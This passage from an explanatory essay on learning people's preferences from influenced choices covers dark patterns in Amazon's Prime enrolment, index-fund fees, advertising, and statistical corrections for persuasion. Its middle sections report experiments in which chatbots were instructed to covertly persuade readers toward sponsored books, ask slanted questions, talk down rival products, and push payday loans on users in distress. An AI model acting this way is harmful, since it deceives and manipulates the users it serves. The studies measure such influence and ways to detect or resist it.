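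The aggressive design included facts about identity theft, so some people may have learned something and come to want the protection. A later experiment by Strahilevitz and other researchers, discussed in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, makes this less convincing as a general explanation. The researchers knew what each participant was trying to do because they had told them all to protect their privacy as fully as they could on a video-streaming site. Preselected options, confusing wording and obstacles still led many participants to give up personal information.

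### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a membership that includes fast delivery, video and music, for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over how customers joined and left it. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company enrolled millions of people without their consent, and gives examples of all four techniques.

In one version of the checkout, which Amazon dropped by October 2022, the page for choosing a delivery speed had free same-day delivery with a free trial of Prime already selected. The page omitted the price of Prime and the fact that the trial would become a paid membership. After choosing a payment method, shoppers saw a page with a large, bright button for joining and a less noticeable way to decline. In 2018 the link for declining on such a page read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price after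 the trial appeared in smaller type. The final total left out the cost of Prime, even for customers who had just joined.

The complaint also describes a menu with a missing option. Customers could subscribe to Prime Video alone for less than the full membership, but the large button on the Prime Video page led to the full membership. To get the cheaper plan, a customer had to notice a small "change" button next to the plan details, pick the other plan on another page and then find the way back.

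Joining Amazon's membership program took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six on a computer and at least eight on a phone. On a computer, the cancellation process spread over four pages with fifteen options. A customer had to open the membership page, then click "Manage Membership", "End Membership", "Continue to Cancel" twice, and finally "End Now". The pages also offered reminders, discounts, a pause and links to Amazon's videos, and clicking almost any of these took the customer out of the process without ending the membership.

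Amazon called this process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and used it from 2016 until about April 2023. According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, which cites internal documents obtained by the news site Insider, cancellations fell 14% after Iliad was introduced. Some customers may have stayed because a discount or a reminder of the benefits changed their minds. However, the FTC alleges that some people who started the process but did not finish it used no Prime services in the following 30 days.

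The complaint says that Amazon judged its Prime department by the number of subscribers, and that executives refused or reversed changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups. One internal memo warned that clarifying the enrolment process would cause a "shock" to business performance. Amazon called the FTC's claims false.

On 17 September 2025, before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled against Amazon on one part of the dispute. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms before taking a customer's billing details. Amazon argued that it disclosed the terms at the same moment as it obtained consent to use those details for Prime. Chun concluded that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on this point, according to Courthouse News. He left for trial the question of whether cancelling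 was simple.

The jury never answered that question because the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, which had begun on 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers had joined unintentionally or had trouble leaving, so the refunds average about $43 each, slightly less than three monthly payments. The order requires a clear button for declining Prime, clear disclosure of the terms, and a way to cancel that is as accessible as the way to join.

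Amazon admitted no guilt. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company and its executives had always followed the law and worked hard to make joining and cancelling simple (Smith, 2025). Amazon also said that the order largely matched the process it had already used for several years, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. The judge's finding about billing details is therefore better established than the FTC's account of what Amazon intended, though the FTC supports that account with quotations from company documents.

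### What a subscription record would suggest

A system might try to infer how much people valued Prime from records of who joined, who paid each month and who left. Many members did value it, but the records would also include people who didn't know they were members and people who knew but had given up on the cancellation pages.

Suppose 100 accidental members don't want the service at all. If ten of them notice the charge in the first month and cancel, the record shows 90 people staying and 10 leaving. Under the logistic choice model, the estimated value of membership would be about 2.2 units higher than that of leaving. If the cancellation pages are so difficult that five of the ten give up, the record shows 95 staying and 5 leaving. The estimate then rises to about 2.9 because leaving is harder, although the service is no better and nobody likes it more.

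Records of what members used would be more informative than records of payments, but they can also mislead. An accidental member who keeps shopping at Amazon may get faster delivery automatically and appear to be using the membership on purpose. When someone opens the cancellation pages and then stays, the record is easier to interpret, because that person at least considered leaving. Amazon's designers had this information. According to the FTC, some departing customers also said in surveys that they were leaving because they had never meant to sign up.

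### Rules on interface design

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act explicitly bans online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Official guidance may address specific practices listed in the article, including making a service harder to end than to join. The ban excludes practices already covered by EU consumer and data-protection law, and it applies only to platforms, so ordinary online shops are covered by the older laws. From 19 June 2026, a separate directive requires online sellers to provide an easy-to-find function for withdrawing from a contract throughout the withdrawal period, usually 14 days.

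American federal law relies on more general provisions. According to Manikandan in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the FTC acts against dark patterns mainly under its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, and some critics think it uses that power too little. It can also use ROSCA for subscriptions. The FTC had adopted a broader "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. The Amazon settlement came less than three months later, and Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule* treats it as evidence of how much the FTC can achieve with existing laws. But the settlement binds only Amazon and the executives who signed it, and other companies can still argue about what counts as a simple way to cancel.

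### Whether any design is neutral

A designer accused of manipulation might reply that no arrangement is neutral, just as the food in a cafeteria has to be displayed in some order. A new worker has to start either enrolled in the retirement plan or not, and requiring everyone to choose is also a design decision with its own effects. It therefore seems arbitrary to say that one arrangement distorts what people want and another reveals it.

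The premise is right, but designs still differ in who sets them and why. An employer that enrols its workers automatically would lose nothing if they all read the form carefully. A seller that rejects a clearer page because fewer people would sign up is making money from customers' confusion. An observer can often tell these cases apart by asking whether the designer would lose income if the people choosing understood everything.

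Even so, the line is hard to draw exactly. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviews 20 academic papers along with laws and regulatory documents, and finds related concerns but no single agreed definition. Motive alone isn't enough to draw the line either. Google pays for its default position out of self-interest, yet nearly all the Google users in the search experiment kept it when asked to choose. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every browser would leave consumers worse off by an average of $73 a year each, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. A well-meaning employer can also choose a bad default, for example by enrolling someone who urgently needs the money to pay off expensive debts.

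Beshears and colleagues say governments should offer advice, including through defaults, only where several measures of what people want agree. Automatic enrolment meets that standard fairly well, since many workers say they should save more and most join when their employer makes them choose. The preselected Prime trial meets it poorly for the people who cancelled as soon as they discovered they had joined.

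## Advertising and paid recommendations, from people and from chatbots

Advertisers and paid advisers try to change what people believe about a product or how much they like it. A hidden fee or an awkward cancellation page, by contrast, can raise sales without making anyone think better of the product. The influence of advertisers and paid advisers is easiest to study when products are nearly identical, because buyers then have little reason of their own to pay more for one than another.

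### Why investors pay more for the same shares

In 2000, American savers could choose among 85 retail funds that tracked the S&P 500. *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2003) reports that the cheapest charged 0.095% of the investment a year and the most expensive charged 2.68%. Yet the most expensive fund held 1.1% of all the money in these funds, while the cheapest held 1.4%. The number of funds had more than quintupled since 1992, but average fees had risen.

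Hortaçsu and Syverson attribute much of the spread to the difficulty of comparing funds. In their model, fairly small search costs are enough to keep expensive funds in business. They suspect that first-time investors, who entered the market in large numbers in the 1990s, drove the shift of money toward expensive funds. Investors also seemed to value features other than the shares a fund held, such as its age and the number of other funds its company offered.

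The fund industry has argued that people who pay more are buying better service. Choi and colleagues tested this by asking 730 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real S&P 500 index funds without dealing with the fund companies. Participants received no advice or customer service, so the best choice was to put everything in the cheapest fund. Their pay depended on how the funds later performed. Each of the 391 Harvard staff members stood to lose $94 by choosing the most expensive portfolio instead of the cheapest, while the other participants, who were business students and undergraduates, competed for a single prize.

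Almost no one minimised their fees. Among participants who had only the funds' official prospectuses, staff overpaid by 2.01% of the investment, undergraduates by 1.22% and business students by 1.12%. These groups knew more about finance than the typical American investor. A one-page summary of the fees helped a little, but 90% of the staff and undergraduates who received it, and 81% of the business students, still failed to minimise their fees. Difficulty finding the fees therefore explains only part of the problem.

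Many participants were chasing past returns. A fund's average return since its launch depends mostly on when it was launched, and the researchers had picked funds for which higher returns since launch tended to come with higher fees. Some students received a sheet listing those returns, and they put more money into the fund with the highest figure. Every number on the sheet was true, and it carried the usual warning that past performance does not guarantee future results, so an advertiser can evidently mislead investors without telling them anything false.

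Because the researchers chose these funds to make past returns misleading, the experiment may overstate how badly people choose from an ordinary list. *Why Do Index Funds Have Market Power?* (Brown, Egan and colleagues, 2023) covers index funds of all kinds, using market data from 2000 to 2020. Fees still varied widely in 2020, even though many low-cost funds had entered the market. They varied only about a fifth as much within workplace retirement plans, where savers choose from a short menu and receive the fees in a standard format. Employers may have kept the worst funds off those menus, but Brown and colleagues also estimate that savers inside the plans were about twice as sensitive to fees as those outside.

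They use the comparison to separate three reasons for holding an expensive fund: not knowing about cheaper ones, not getting round to switching, and liking the fund. In their simulations, removing the information problem cuts the average fee that retail investors pay by 52%. Making everyone reconsider their holdings each month cuts it by only 22%, because people without good information often choose badly again. Doing both cuts it by 81%. Even well-informed investors did not always choose the cheapest fund, so some of the spread probably reflects taste.

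Brown and colleagues find that financial advisers distort demand for index funds, but that removing their conflicts of interest would barely change fees. By 2021, most sales were of funds that paid advisers little or nothing for selling them. Earlier studies of less transparent financial products found larger conflicts.

### Whether advertising informs, persuades or adds to the product

Economists have three main accounts of what advertising does, and each gives a purchase a different weight as evidence of what the buyer wants.

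Informative advertising tells people that a product exists, what it costs or what it can do. This makes their choices better evidence of what they want, as Elizabeth's reminder about the marathon did for Miguel's choice. But this account is limited because advertisers select which facts to present, as in the example of the sheet of past returns.

If advertising persuades, it makes people more likely to buy a product without making it better for them. The purchase then reflects the seller's influence as well as the buyer's wants, so an observer should treat it as weaker evidence of those wants. High-fee index funds fit this account well. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, people who chose these funds sensed a mistake and were more inclined to change their minds if a professional advised it.

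Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed another possibility in 1993, treating an advertisement as a good that complements the product, as a slice of lemon might complement a drink. On this view, advertising can change what people get from a product without fooling them or changing their underlying tastes. Beshears and colleagues cite this work when they discuss the appeal of the Coke bottle, and note that advertising has linked Coke in people's minds with family, friends and small-town America.

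A purchase prompted by advertising can be good evidence that the person values the product while the advertising continues, but it doesn't show that the advertising did them any good. Suppose someone's comfort at a party is worth 10 without mouthwash and 10.5 with it, and mouthwash costs 1, so they don't buy it. An advertisement then makes them anxious about their breath, and the party is now worth 7 without mouthwash and 9.5 with it. They buy the mouthwash and end up with 8.5, which is less than the 10 they had before. Buying is the right decision once they have seen the advertisement, because mouthwash is now worth 2.5 to them. But the purchase is evidence only of the difference between the two options, and an advertiser can widen that difference by making the alternative worse.

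Giving buyers the full facts can help to tell persuasion from the other two, as it did with the broken bicycle that Bill sold to Anne, because only buyers the seller misled should want to switch. The test works less well when an advertisement has left a false impression that the new facts don't address.

### A chatbot that promotes books

A chatbot can do all three things in one conversation, and it can adapt what it writes to each customer. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much this matters. In January and February 2026 they asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10. The participants expected to receive the book they picked. (For practical reasons the researchers eventually paid them its price instead, but nobody knew this until the data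 were in.)

For each participant, a computer randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

In the chat-placement group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally. In the persuasion group, it had instructions to talk people into choosing the sponsored book. A third chat group faced the same persuasion but got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title. In the last group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

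Afterwards the participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and made that choice again after the researchers told them which books were sponsored.

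| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
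| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they suited readers no better, on average, than the others. A chatbot that only helped people find the right book would therefore have left the sponsored share near 20%. Moving from search placement to chat placement changed the share little, and the difference could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34 percentage points over chat placement, so at least a third of the people in that group ended up with a sponsored book because the model had promoted it. A system that learned from these purchases would overestimate the appeal of the sponsored books, which sold more because they had been randomly chosen and then promoted.

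The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's descriptions of the books. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. When the models concealed the promotion, they persuaded fewer people, but hardly anyone detected it. Most participants who missed the persuasion had noticed nothing at all. When participants in the ordinary persuasion group did report bias, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

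The models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals. They praised it heavily and often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. They attached warnings to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. Outright false claims were rare. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model talked down the alternatives, which fits the mouthwash example. However, the researchers did not vary these techniques experimentally, and some readers may have prompted more of them than others.

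The five models did not differ significantly. They promoted the books because their operator had told them to, not because training on users' approval had taught them to. The experiment covered one cheap product and one short session, so it can't show whether people would become warier with practice or more careful with larger sums.

### What keeping the book shows

In the three persuasion groups, about 460 people initially kept their book instead of taking the dollar. After the researchers explained what had happened, 84% of them kept it again. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had convinced people rather than just getting them to comply.

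There is a good case for this reading. People who had faced persuasion kept their books at least as often as those who had used the search page, and were about equally confident that the book suited them. Every title came from a reader-compiled list of the decade's best books, and the system had matched it to the person's request. Several of the five books on the screen may have been equally good choices. If so, the chatbot was like a bookseller who recommends the most profitable of several good books, and the customer lost little or nothing.

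However, the participants were choosing between a book and a dollar, not between two books. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $3 and another on the screen at $5. The reader will keep the sponsored book both times, so the results won't show the $2 loss from the chatbot's advice. The explanation also named the sponsored titles without correcting what the chatbot had written about the others, so a reader who had rejected a good book because of an unfair warning still had only that warning to judge it by.

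The dollar test also provides little information about most participants, because nearly two thirds took the dollar the first time, so their chosen book was apparently worth less than $1 to them. The published rates also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, which may hide some of the regret. In the ordinary persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book later switched to the cash. Even if all 26 had picked sponsored books, and sponsored books made up 61% of the books people had kept, only about 28% of the people with sponsored books changed their minds.

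The explanation had some effect. In the persuasion groups, 73 people gave up their book for the dollar and 11 switched the other way, compared with 10 and 5 in the search group. Being the target of a sales pitch apparently bothered a minority of people.

The result makes it unlikely that the chatbot was pushing bad books on people, but it is much weaker evidence that they had found the book they would have wanted most. A more direct test would let participants choose again from the same five books, this time with neutral descriptions. If most of them stayed with the sponsored title, that would be stronger evidence that they were really convinced, though some might stay out of habit or because they remembered the earlier descriptions. Under Becker and Murphy's account, the chatbot's enthusiasm could also have made the book more enjoyable, but testing this would require asking readers after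 they had finished it.

### Steering a shopper with a question

A shopping assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers. Each case had two products, and a model asked the shopper one question about what mattered more. A separate recommender saw the products, the question and the answer, but not which product had a sponsor.

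One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Pair B is more comfortable, while pair A is much better on another quality. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mainly about comfort will answer "comfort", and so will a shopper who cares mainly about that other quality, because comfort still matters more to them than battery life. The recommender suggests B to both. On Li's scale, the second shopper gets 0.525 from B and would have got 0.76 from A. Everyone behaved honestly and sensibly after the question was asked, but the shopper's answer didn't help distinguish between the two products.

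Li ran 40 cases with three kinds of instruction. When Li told the model to ask a useful question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should stay helpful, did not change that share. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's raised the share to 70%, making 12 of the 40 simulated shoppers worse off and none better off. Replacing the recommender with a simple statistical program gave almost the same result, so the problem was the question rather than how the recommender used the answer.

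This form of influence would be hard to spot from the final recommendation. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. When asked separately about the questions, the judge found that all 20 had missed the real trade-off. An auditor would therefore need to see the questions as well as the answers. Li also tested a safeguard that added a second, neutral question whenever the first answer left too much in doubt. It worked, but no better than asking the neutral question in the first place.

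The shoppers and their tastes were invented, and the assistant did harm only when explicitly instructed to, so Li's test shows that the method can work but not whether any shopping service uses it. The method matters for preference learning because the usual way to resolve uncertainty about what someone wants is to ask them, and this method lets an interested party write the question.

### A prompt that removes the sponsor's advantage

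Users can sometimes protect themselves with a short instruction. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which a model plays a travel-booking assistant whose hidden instructions mention a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. The user wants to fly to Mumbai and can take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. Two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

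When the user asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the figures fell to 1% and zero. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well, at 2.4% for the open-weight models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective and left the open-weight models' average at 20.1%.

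Much of the success probably comes from the word "cheapest" rather than the table. A model that follows the instruction can't recommend a flight that costs twice as much. This is useful to travellers, who often want the cheapest reasonable flight, but someone who wants a good novel has no similar rule to give the model. Users also have to suspect a problem before they ask for protection, and most people in the book experiment suspected nothing.

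Maier and colleagues got a more troubling result when they told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then presented a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not test whether the prompts would reduce this behavior. They counted promotions with a keyword search, which can mistake a warning for a promotion, though a check of 30 replies suggested that such errors were rare.

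### Sellers' influence on AI shoppers

When a person hands the shopping over to an AI agent, sellers can aim their advertising at the agent. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how well this works by putting a price on each sales phrase. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model picked it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence when it costs a fraction $g$ more, the sentence is worth

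$$g^* = \inf\{\, g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \,\}.$$

For GPT-4o, the claim that 10,000 customers had chosen a pair of headphones was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
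| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product's card put the same fact as 1 in 10 returning it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

Counting how often a model picks the promoted product would have missed most of these differences. At equal prices, GPT-4o nearly always chose the headphones with few left in stock and always chose the best-selling pair, but it stopped choosing the scarce pair after a price rise of about 2%. It also picked the product that came first in 56.3% of trials, more often than chance, so the researchers had to alternate the order.

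A sentence can influence a model's choice without misleading it. If 10,000 people really did choose the headphones, a sensible shopper might pay somewhat more for them. The effect in the last row of the table is harder to defend. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same fact, but GPT-4o would accept a price 22.3% higher for the product with the favourable wording, while the difference in wording had no effect on Llama's choices.

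The full study covered seven models and 113,472 trials, but only six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The models also had to choose between two products, whereas a real shopping agent might read reviews or look elsewhere. The percentages shifted by several points when the researchers rephrased the task, so the ranking of the sentences is more reliable than the figures. Even so, the results suggest that a record of what agents bought would partly reflect how a particular model responds to sellers' wording, which the person paying may never have seen.

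### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by late October they had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The advertisements appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Google has put advertisements in the AI summaries on its search pages since 2024 or 2025, depending on the device, and Maier and colleagues note that it had extended them to eleven more countries by December 2025.

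Under OpenAI's original rules, ChatGPT shows an ad below its answer when a product fits the conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. The company promised to label ads, keep them separate from the answer and let users dismiss them. It also said that it would not sell conversations to advertisers, and that during the test it would keep ads away from minors and from topics such as health and politics. When OpenAI announced picture ads for users of its image generator, it repeated that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*.

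If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements are quite unlike the persuasion in the book experiment, where the model that answered the reader's questions was also used to persuade on the sponsor's behalf. An advertisement under an answer is closer to what the placement groups saw, and sponsorship had little effect on what those groups chose. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that the answers stay independent, because a slanted conversation can look reasonable, as in Li's headphone example.

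The separation may also become less clear. OpenAI planned from the start to let users question an advertiser inside the chat, and in September 2026 it began testing business-sponsored agents with a few American advertisers. In October it said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). A sponsored agent that answers a shopper's questions would be much like the labelled chatbot in the book experiment, which got more than half of its customers to choose a sponsored title despite the label.

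## What a learner infers from influenced choices, and how far it can correct the error

A learner that relies on the logistic choice model counts an interested party's influence as part of the value the chooser places on an option, because the model has no term for influence. Adding one helps only if the learner can find out how strong the influence was.

### Adding influence to the choice model

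The *log-odds* of a choice are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. In the basic model they equal the difference in value. If an interested party also pushes people toward A, with a strength $m$ on the same scale as value, then

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = (v_A - v_B) + m.$$

Suppose A is the worse option by 0.5, and a seller pushes people toward it with a strength of 1.5. The log-odds of choosing A are then 1.0, so 73% of people choose it, compared with 38% without the push. A learner that leaves out the push, $m$, treats the whole 1.0 as a difference in value and wrongly concludes that A is the better option.

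As in the broker example, more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong estimate. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference narrows from about 0.56–1.44 after 100 choices to 0.96–1.04 after 10,000, still far from the true difference of −0.5.

Averaging over people with different tastes doesn't help either, because everyone's log-odds include the same $m$. The pushes would cancel only if they favoured A for some people and B for others about equally, and a company that sells A has no reason to push half its customers toward B.

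The learner also can't determine both the difference in value between the options and the push toward A by fitting them to the choices. A difference of 1.0 with no push, a difference of 0 with a push of 1.0, and a difference of −0.5 with a push of 1.5 all predict that 73% will choose A. Comparing A with a third option won't help if the push toward A is the same in every comparison, because a push of 1.5 would then make A look 1.5 better than it is each time.

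In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Bernheim shows that the difficulty remains even when everyone agrees on how people choose. Two invented economists, Norman and Norma, agree that people consider the options that score above a threshold on one measure, then pick the one that scores highest on another. Norman thinks the first measure is how much people like an option and the second is how noticeable it is. Norma thinks the reverse. They predict the same choices in every situation but disagree about which choices are good for people. Surveys of how satisfied people feel might settle the matter, but Bernheim expects satisfaction to correlate with both measures, because attractive options tend to be noticeable too.

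### Removing the push at random

A learner can recover both the difference in value and the push if someone switches off the push for a random selection of choices. In the example, 38% of people choose A when nobody is pushing them, and the log-odds of 38% are −0.5, which is the true difference in value. The log-odds in the other group are 1.0, so the push must be 1.5. With 1,000 choices in each group, the margin of error is about 0.13 for the value difference and 0.19 for the push. StubHub's 2015 experiment had roughly this design, showing full prices to a random half of its visitors.

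The selection has to be random. Suppose the seller drops the push only for customers who already prefer A by 1.0. Then 73% of people choose A in both groups, and the push appears to have no effect.

The push also has to disappear completely. If 0.5 of it remains after the switch, the learner will estimate a value difference of 0 and a push of 1.0, and will treat the two options as equally good. The debriefing in the e-book experiment had this weakness, because it left the chatbot's descriptions uncorrected. The correction also assumes that the push adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Results from two groups can't test this assumption, because a model with two free parameters will fit any two percentages exactly.

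Sometimes there is no neutral version of a choice to compare with. A privacy form, for example, has to treat silence as either consent or refusal. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work through a case in which 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. They assume that customers get one form or the other at random, that no one rejects an option because it is the default, and that people who would choose the same thing on both forms want what they choose.

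On these assumptions, the 40% who opt in would share their data on either form, and the 35% who opt out would refuse on either form. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and 53% of them (40 out of 75) want to share. The other 25% go along with whichever default they meet. If everyone in this last group wants privacy, 40% of all customers want to share. If none of them do, the figure is 65%.

The logistic model with a push gives a single answer to the same problem. If the default pushes equally hard in both directions, the push is about 0.5 and roughly 53% of customers would share without it. But the two percentages aren't enough to tell whether the push is equal, so the range from 40% to 65% is better supported.

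To narrow the range, an analyst needs to know something about the people whom the default sways. The analyst could assume that they want the same things as unaffected people of the same age and income. Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how carefully people choose, for example by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number first, and seeing whose choices change. It isn't safe to assume that the unaffected people represent everyone, because in data on a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to their wish to enrol.

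The method also fails when people make the same mistake under every version the analyst observes. If both privacy forms conceal that the company sells the data, some customers will consistently agree to something they misunderstand, and the method will count their agreement as a real preference. A company that writes all the forms can easily arrange this.

### Options the chooser never saw

Hiding an option prevents people from comparing it with the others, which leads a learner into a somewhat different error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also stocks a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer a preference for flashy packaging,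 higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The *choice set* is the set of options from which a person actually chose. When there are more than two, the logistic model becomes

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{e^{v_c}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{v_{c'}}},$$

where $C$ is the choice set and $c$ is the option chosen. If the learner wrongly includes an option in $C$, it treats that option as one the person considered and turned down, and marks down its value accordingly.

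Suppose the cheap pack is better by 1.0, but 80% of shoppers notice only the flashy one and buy it. The 20% who see both buy the flashy pack 27% of the time. About 85% of all shoppers therefore buy the flashy pack, and a learner that models every shopper as having seen both will estimate that the flashy pack is better by about 1.8.

A learner could describe this as a push of about 2.8 toward the flashy pack, but that description would predict badly once the products changed. If the cheap pack improved until it was 3.0 better, a learner assuming a constant push would predict that 44% of shoppers still buy the flashy one. In fact 81% would, because most shoppers still haven't noticed the cheap one. To correct the error, the learner needs to know how many people saw each option.

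Freedman and colleagues studied such errors in small simulated worlds. A simulated person shows a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot infers how much the person minds lava and delay. In one set of trials, the robot assumed the person had all of their real options plus others, including a better route that wasn't actually available. It earned 0.228 fewer points of reward on average than a robot that knew the person's real options. When the robot also left out some of the real options, the average loss was 2.059 points.

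These averages come from 24 trials of each kind, and a few very large losses account for much of the larger average. The median loss was zero in both cases, while the worst was 24.7. The very large losses happened when the person's route was the worst of the routes the robot considered. The robot then inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. The peanut shopper is in the same position, having bought the worse of the two packs the robot considered.

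More reassuringly, the paper finds that the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets were just as likely to be swapped. But a seller who hides an option usually does so because buyers would have picked it, so these two conditions are unlikely to hold where an interested party is involved.

Freedman and colleagues also suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. This advice suits cases where people fail to consider some options by accident, but it doesn't help the peanut robot, which wrongly assumed that the shopper had more options than they did. Their suggestion to check the choice set with the person seems more useful here. A shopping site could also record what each customer's screen displayed, although the customer may not notice every option on it.

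### Six ways to estimate what people want

Beshears and colleagues describe their six methods for estimating normative preferences as complementary, since none is ideal. All six can help with ordinary mistakes, but an interested party can interfere with any of them, some more easily than others.

*Structural estimation* means building a full model of behaviour, including mistakes, fitting it to data, and deciding which parts of the fitted model represent the person's interests. An economist might estimate both people's attitude to risk and their tendency to overweight the present, then count the first as part of their interests and treat the second as a mistake. The choice model with a push is a small example. Beshears and colleagues warn that such models take a lot of work to build and can mislead if they describe behaviour wrongly. A seller can make a correct model wrong by changing tactics.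 Suppose the learner has measured a push of 1.5 and subtracts it from new data. If the seller then redesigns the page so that the push is 2.5, the corrected estimate is +0.5 and A looks better again.

*Active decisions* remove the default. One employer told new workers to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its savings plan, and about 95% answered, some after repeated reminders. The share who joined was between the shares under automatic enrolment and under a default of not joining, slightly closer to the former. Making people choose works well against inertia, so it would help with a free trial that renews automatically, but it doesn't change what people believe when they choose. Everyone in the e-book experiment made an active decision, and a company required to ask customers a direct question can still word it confusingly.

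Another method gives more weight to experienced choosers, who have had time to learn and to do things they were putting off. This works best where mistakes bring quick feedback, such as a late fee. A middle-aged worker gets no such feedback about retirement saving. People also seem to learn little from the experience of others. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, their employees lost the company stock in their retirement accounts, but workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' stock. A seller can keep its customers inexperienced by changing its fees often. Its long-standing customers may also be a misleading sample, because if disappointed customers leave, the ones who remain after five years are those who like the service and those who never noticed the charge.

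Averaging many people's choices can't remove an influence they share, and may spread it. Beshears and colleagues suggest that averages could serve as defaults, or as information for people who want to know what others chose. If a seller influenced the choices being averaged, these uses would pass that influence on to people the seller had never reached.

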